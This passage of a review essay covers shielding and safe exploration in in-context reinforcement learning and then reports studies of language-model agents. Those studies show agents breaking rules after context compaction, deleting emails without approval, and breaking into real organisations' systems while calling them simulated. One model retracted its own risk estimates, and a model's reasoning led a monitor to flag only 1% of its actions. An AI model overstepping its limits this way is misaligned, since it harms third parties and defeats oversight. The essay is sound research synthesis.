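Average cost also doesn't show how violations are distributed. On Ant, A-Lag exceeded the budget about half as often as plain distillation, but by an average of 12 instead of 6, so the total excess was about the same. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag had a slightly lower average cost than plain distillation but more frequent violations. Kwon and colleagues note that earlier work on this problem, including the tests of SCARED, reported only the average.

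Neither version guarantees safety. The extra network predicts only the cost of the next step, so it can't detect when a harmless step leads into a cluster of obstacles. The student also copies a teacher that exceeded its own budget in about 5% of grid-world episodes and 12% to 33% of navigation episodes, depending on the task and the quality of its controller. The new students did far better than the 2025–26 baseline on the running tasks, where the earlier students never earned a positive reward. But the two studies used different test tasks and training sets, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the teacher. The grid was also larger, with 13 by 13 cells and 50 obstacles, so the grid-world costs can't be compared with those of SCARED.

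### A shield that keeps to the remaining budget

A SCARED policy receives the remaining budget as an input, but nothing checks whether its chosen action is likely to exceed that budget. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add such a check. Four networks, trained in advance and then frozen, each predict how much cost the rest of the episode will bring if the agent takes a given action. The predictions depend on the history, so they can change as the agent learns about the room. The barrier is the remaining budget minus the highest of the four:

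$$b(a) = B - \max_i \hat Q_i(a).$$

If the barrier is zero or more, the action keeps its probability. If it is negative, the shield multiplies the probability by $e^{b(a)}$ and then rescales the probabilities, much as the glucose shield did with dangerous doses. Suppose the remaining budget is 3 and the four predictions for an action are 1, 1, 2 and 6. The shield uses the highest prediction, so the barrier is 3 − 6 = −3 and the shield multiplies the action's probability by about 0.05. The average prediction, 2.5, would have fit the budget. For continuous actions, the shield samples eight candidates from the policy and chooses among them in the same way.

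Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on how the barrier changes in one step. Let $b_t(a_t)$ be the barrier of the chosen action and $b_{t+1}$ the highest barrier among the actions available at the next step. Then

$$b_{t+1} \ \ge\ b_t(a_t) - \Delta_t - L\varepsilon .$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is how far the predicted cost of $a_t$ fell below the sum of this step's cost and the lowest predicted cost from the next step. The last term accounts for errors in predicting the next internal state, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest such error and $L$ is how sensitive the cost predictions are to these errors. If the barrier is 2, the shortfall is 0.5, $L = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, then at least one action at the next step has a barrier of 1 or more.

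Kwon and colleagues state that the bound does not certify closed-loop safety, which is safety over a whole run in which each action affects what follows. The shield may still pick an action with a negative barrier, and these errors accumulate. If they use up 1 unit at every step, a 30-step episode could exceed its budget by 30, which is the maximum total cost of 30 steps in SafeDarkRoom. The deployed shield is also more lenient than the theorem's, because it multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5 before comparing it with the predictions.

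### What the shield changed

Kwon and colleagues trained the agents in rooms with obstacles near the centre and tested them on 100 tasks with obstacles near the edges, again without range sensing. They tested the running robots with 100 speed limits from the training range. The table gives averages over all episodes for three of the five tasks.

| Task | Reward, SCARED | Reward, with shield | Cost, SCARED | Cost, with shield |
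|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 248 | 324 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah | 253 | 154 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

In SafeDarkRoom, the agent reached its goal in 90% of episodes instead of 62%, with about half as many hits. On HalfCheetah, cost fell by 81% but reward fell by 39%. Budgets there ranged from 0 to 5 and averaged 2.5, so SCARED's average cost was already below the average budget. The agent therefore gave up much of that reward for safety that the limit did not require. The model predicted HalfCheetah's internal states least accurately. In about a fifth of decisions, none of the sampled actions passed the check, and sampling 16 instead of 4 did not help.

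The gains depend on both the check and extra training, in which the shielded agent's network learns to predict the next internal state, reward and cost. In SafeDarkRoom, only the combination brought the cost down. The training without the check gave a cost of 2.00, and the check without the training gave 1.75, both above SCARED's 1.66.

In Point and Car, the shielded agent at first incurred more cost than SCARED. Its cost was lower from the third episode in Point and the second in Car, by an average of 25% and 20% over the remaining episodes. In a separate test across many budgets, which counted every episode, the reductions were only 2% and 1%. The higher cost in the early episodes may have cancelled most of the later reduction.

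The check probably caused neither effect. When the agent sampled only one action, so the shield had no alternatives to choose from, that action passed in more than 99% of decisions in both tasks. The budgets of 10 to 50 were well above typical costs of 3 or 4, so the shield rarely had reason to intervene. The extra training more likely caused both effects by producing a policy that found the goal sooner and hit more obstacles on the way.

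The shielded agents stayed within the average limit at most budget settings and exceeded it mainly when the budget was close to zero. A designer would choose a budget that small when mistakes could cause serious harm, but it leaves the agent almost no room to learn from them.

### When the agent outlives its training

A growing history can eventually make an agent less safe. Kwon and colleagues ran the shielded Point and Car agents for 100 episodes, although their training histories covered only about 20. In Point, the cost per episode rose from 1.7 at episode 20 to 11.5 at episode 100. In Car, the agent reached its goal in 91% of runs at episode 20 and 4% at episode 50.

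The policy read only the latest 1,500 steps, as in training, so an overlong input can't explain the decline. A possible cause is that the agent loses its record of a danger after avoiding it for long enough. If it hits an obstacle in its second episode and avoids it afterwards, the collision eventually leaves the window. The window then also looks unlike a training history, which begins with an agent that is still exploring. The experiments don't test this explanation.

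Training on longer histories delays the problem. In SafeDarkRoom, an agent trained on 300-step histories was safer at episode 10 than one trained on 1,500-step histories, with a cost of 1.1 against 2.4. By episode 50, the first agent's cost had risen to 4.7 and the second's had fallen to 0.6, so choosing between them after a short trial would have meant picking the wrong one. Clearing the history every 20 episodes might also help, but the agent would then have to find the obstacles again.

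### Must an agent cause harm to learn where it lies?

In these tasks, a collision is often the only evidence of an obstacle. If the 25 obstacles in SafeDarkRoom were spread evenly, an agent that explored ten new cells would hit about three of them, no matter how good its memory was. The November teacher avoids a hazard only after it has incurred a cost there. In the running tasks, its search ends when it incurs its first cost, because the robot discovers the hidden speed limit by exceeding it.

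According to *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), a fundamental obstacle to safe exploration is that an agent has to find out which actions are catastrophic without trying them. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that an agent guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour in every environment has to keep exploring, and that in a dangerous environment it will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. An agent that must survive has to give up that guarantee and leave some actions untested.

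A cost budget avoids the obstacle by allowing some harm. This is reasonable for a robot that can bump into a few boxes, but it makes no sense where one mistake is fatal, because the agent has no next episode in which to use its history.

Other approaches bring in knowledge from outside the agent's experience. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them. Very little prior knowledge is enough to pick the safer option. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), an agent learned from feedback on imagined behaviour in a navigation task with a trap. Its model classified every unsafe state correctly without the agent having visited any. This method requires someone who can recognise the danger from a description.

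An agent can also make its dangerous mistakes in simulation. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) allows safety violations in a simulator but requires every policy used in the real task to meet the safety limit in expectation. Training produces a set of good policies for different tasks and one cautious policy that is safe in all of them. In the real task, the agent starts with the cautious policy and mixes in the others as it gathers evidence. Suppose the cautious policy has a cost of 2, a promising alternative might have a cost of 14, and the limit is 5. The agent can use the alternative in at most a quarter of episodes, since $0.75\times 2 + 0.25\times 14 = 5$. The average stays within the limit, although a single episode may have a cost of 14.

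The proof requires a policy that is safe in every possible task and a real task drawn from the same distribution as the simulated ones. Moving the obstacles to the edges of the rooms violates the second condition.

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, object to limits on average cost because they permit violations in particular states. They instead estimate the probability that the agent never breaks the safety rule, given its physical state $x$ and its belief $b$ about which task it faces:

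$$Q(x,b,a) = g(x)\sum_{o} P(o\mid x,b,a)\ \max_{a'} Q(x',b',a') .$$

Here $g(x)$ is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 otherwise, and $x'$ and $b'$ are the state and the updated belief after observation $o$. At the dark junction with a pit on one side, moving immediately has a value of 0.5 if the pit is equally likely to be on either side, while using the reliable sensor until it gives a reading has a value of 1. The calculation therefore favours harmless ways of learning wherever they exist.

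SafeDarkRoom has no such sensor, so the agent can only stay where it is or choose the cell it considers least risky. Its initial belief about where the obstacles are also comes from the training rooms, where they cluster near the centre. An agent that had learned this pattern well would expect the edges to be safe, but most of the obstacles in the test rooms are at the edges.

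## Do the same failures appear in language-model agents?

Language-model agents can also stop following a safety rule when their memory changes. In a test of seven models, no agent broke a rule that was still in its full history. After software condensed that history into a summary, agents broke the rule in 30% of runs. Longer histories have less consistent effects, and some models refuse harmful requests more often as the history grows. In four incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its models broke into outside organisations' systems, and two of the models explained away evidence that those systems were real.

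### What carries over

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or an email account. The model writes a tool call, and software runs it and adds the output to the text the model reads before its next step. This text, called the context, serves as the agent's memory. The model is a transformer trained partly by reinforcement learning, and its weights usually stay fixed during a task. The agent observes only part of its environment. For example, it may be unable to check directly whether a server belongs to an exercise or to a real company.

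Safety training for language-model agents rarely sets an explicit limit on cost. Instead, developers reward refusals and respect for boundaries, and deployers add rules in plain text. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes training tasks that have no legitimate solution, where the model earns reward only by accepting failure. Without an explicit cost limit, most experiments on these agents count broken rules or completed harmful requests, and have no budget $d$ to compare the results with.

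Language models are also trained on far broader data than robots are. Few single observations are clearly out-of-distribution for a model trained on much of the internet, but a whole history of observations can still be out-of-distribution because of its length or mix of contents.

### When a summary drops the rule

When an agent nears its maximum context length, the surrounding software usually has a model summarise the work so far, and the agent continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. It gives a transformer something like a recurrent memory, because each summary builds on the previous one and anything a summary omits is lost unless it is also stored elsewhere, such as in a file.

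In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule early in a session, such as never to email anyone outside the company. The agents then did harmless tasks until they received a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke it when the full history was in context. After one compaction of that history, they broke it in 30% of runs. They took the prohibited action in 47% of runs when they had never received the rule.

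Further tests on one model, GLM-5.1, show that the missing rule caused the violations. The model never broke the rule when it had the full history, but it did in 60% of runs when it had a summary that omitted the rule. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the violations stopped. Chen also swapped summaries between models. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with summaries written by a DeepSeek model. The swap resembles the drone experiment in which researchers copied a disturbed memory into an undisturbed flight. Each figure here comes from only 15 runs.

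The loss mostly affected rules that existed only in the context. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules and by 6 for general safety norms, such as not reading out secret keys, which models often follow without a reminder. In a separate test, the software preserved the system message, and the rules in it lost none of their effect. Chen's summaries were deliberately short, and a higher word limit reduced the violations.

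Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found a similar effect with an agent that reviewed an inbox. The user asked it to suggest emails to delete but to wait for approval before deleting any. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary at 100,000 tokens, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the user's rule and in 28 of the other 75. After compaction, the agent also received a message telling it to continue, which may explain part of the change. Restating the rule reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some of the remaining deletions may come from false content in the summary, which in at least one session described the task as deleting promotional emails.

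Agents sometimes break rules that are still in their context. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary of the context dropped about one of the rules and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. But when agents cheated, they began before the first summary, while all three rules were still in the context.

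### Does a longer history weaken safe behaviour by itself?

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four agents harmful tasks and padded the context with up to 200,000 tokens. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to roughly 10% according to the abstract, but to half its original level according to the main text. GPT-5's rate stayed high.

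Padding also made agents less capable, so a lower refusal rate did not necessarily make them more harmful. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast scored zero even on harmless tasks. A history is more dangerous when it is long enough to weaken refusals but too short to weaken skills. DeepSeek-V3.1 may be a mild example, since with up to 50,000 tokens of padding it refused slightly less often and completed more of the harmful tasks.

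Real histories contain related material instead of random tokens. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026), models investigated a software fault under eight formatting rules, while descriptions of extra tools added about 10,000 tokens. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of its answers at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16. It always included a required incident number over the same turns, so checking only for that number would have missed the problem. Gemma 4 31B obeyed almost perfectly throughout. The rules were harmless stand-ins for real safety rules, and compliance with those may decline at a different rate.

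Gamage attributes the decline to diluted attention, as in the earlier calculation, where a cue's share of attention shrank as records accumulated. In the two models that also received neutral descriptions of similar length, the content of the tool descriptions, rather than their length, accounted for 62% to 100% of the effect. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which the cue's share among 1,000 records falls from 13% to 5% if the other records have a match score of 1 instead of 0. Related text could therefore dilute attention to a rule sooner than irrelevant text does. The experiments measured the models' answers rather than their attention, so they don't confirm this mechanism.

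*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that models that handle both images and text more often fail to refuse as they make more tool calls. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a model that refuses immediately makes few calls. A better test of dilution is to repeat the original request later in the run, which reduced failures by an average of 7.6%. Dilution therefore seems to play a modest part.

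More context can also make a model safer. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) tested models on 94 conflicts between a goal and avoiding harm, and fuller descriptions of the situation shifted their preferences towards refusal. Requiring a tool call instead of free text had the opposite effect, raising harmful actions from 48% to 74% of responses. Safety tests based on conversation may therefore underestimate the risk from agents.

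### Models that treated real systems as simulated

Anthropic's four incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model described the real internet as a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 treated outside systems as part of the exercise.

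Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's written reasoning clearly judged the system to be real for about 1% of its actions. Part of this gap arises because Anthropic asked the copies directly, whereas the original model had to raise the question itself. But that doesn't explain why the original reasoning treated 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation.

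An agent that updated its beliefs soundly would have become more confident that its surroundings were real as this evidence accumulated. For example, if an agent starts with a 1% probability that its surroundings are real, and each output is 1.5 times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one, twelve independent outputs raise that probability to about 57%. But when Anthropic paused Mythos 5's run at different points and asked about real-world effects, the share of answers that acknowledged them peaked at about 88% shortly after the model committed to its harmful plan, around action 70, then fell to about 15% by action 250.

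Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with a reminder that only named systems were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When one, two or three turns followed the reminder, it stopped in 55%, 45% and 40%. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which the model's own recent activity outweighs an instruction that is still in its context. The test may exaggerate the effect. If the turns after the reminder came from the original run, they showed the model already ignoring the reminder, which would rarely happen in practice if the model stopped immediately 90% of the time.

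Training may have encouraged the mistake. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards assuming they are in one when they are uncertain. This would resemble how the maze agent learned to rely on its location because location had always matched the signal. However, Anthropic found no definitive cause. It also reports that a version of Mythos 5 with more alignment training scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, while the released model scored 4.1.

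### Is this the same failure as in small policies?

The incidents alone are not enough to conclude that memory was at fault. A reckless model with a perfect memory might also have continued, and some of Anthropic's results support this possibility. At one decision point, stronger evidence that the systems were real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said they were real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed near 45%. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the original plan, and in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

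The lack of a working way to quit may also have contributed. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command for doing so did not work. When Anthropic gave the research model a working exit, it quit within four turns in every replay that started when its original target went offline. In replays that started later, after it had debated whether its surroundings were real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

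Some evidence suggests that the accumulated context mattered. In the Mythos 5 run, acknowledgements of real-world effects fell to almost zero after the first compaction but jumped to about 40% after the second. The summary produced by compaction can apparently preserve a mistaken interpretation or weaken it, much as resetting a recurrent memory can help or harm. But this is a single run, and many other things changed during it.

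The *POPGym Arcade* experiments, which isolated the effect of memory, did not include language models. Chen's swapped summaries are the closest equivalent. They show that a defective memory can cause unsafe actions, but the defect was a missing rule, not an irrelevant observation.

The incidents are also weak evidence of how common such behaviour is, because Anthropic found them by searching for harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately enabled internet access. In Anthropic's later simulations, which an automated auditor had designed to provoke misconduct, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so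 in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

### Does uncertainty predict unsafe steps?

Mythos 5 sometimes stated a small probability of real harm, but this rarely changed what it did. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing despite that risk, it retracted that statement in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. In one exchange it lowered its estimate from 5% to 2% or less without any new evidence.

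Measured uncertainty is also unreliable. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested whether confidence scores could predict success for five models on four sets of tool-use tasks. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom support tasks, the probability the model assigned to its first action had an AUROC of 0.23, so the model tended to be more confident when it went on to fail. Averaging the probabilities over all turns raised the AUROC to 0.73, but the same average scored only 0.36 for gpt-oss-20b. Agreement between repeated runs was often the best signal, but an agent can't use it for an irreversible action unless it can run the task somewhere safe first.

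Uncertainty estimates also have a timing problem. *Last Step Matters* (2026) finds that uncertainty early in a long task cannot predict failure, while *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a confidence score at the final step comes too late to help. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) reports that uncertainty helps identify failing runs but is an imperfect guide to when a correction would help.

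All these studies concern task failure, which can differ from harm. An agent that confidently completes a harmful request has succeeded at its task, so a perfect predictor of success would give it a high score.

Even a correct safety judgement may not control what a model does. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that three open-weight models sometimes judged that an action should be blocked but still preferred it to the alternatives. When they altered the models' internal states, a change that pushed the judgement firmly towards "block" had only 1% to 4% as much effect on the preferred action as a change aimed directly at the action.

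A separate monitor can block an action the agent chooses, but a misleading history can affect the monitor too. Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, and one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read that reasoning. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and tool outputs.
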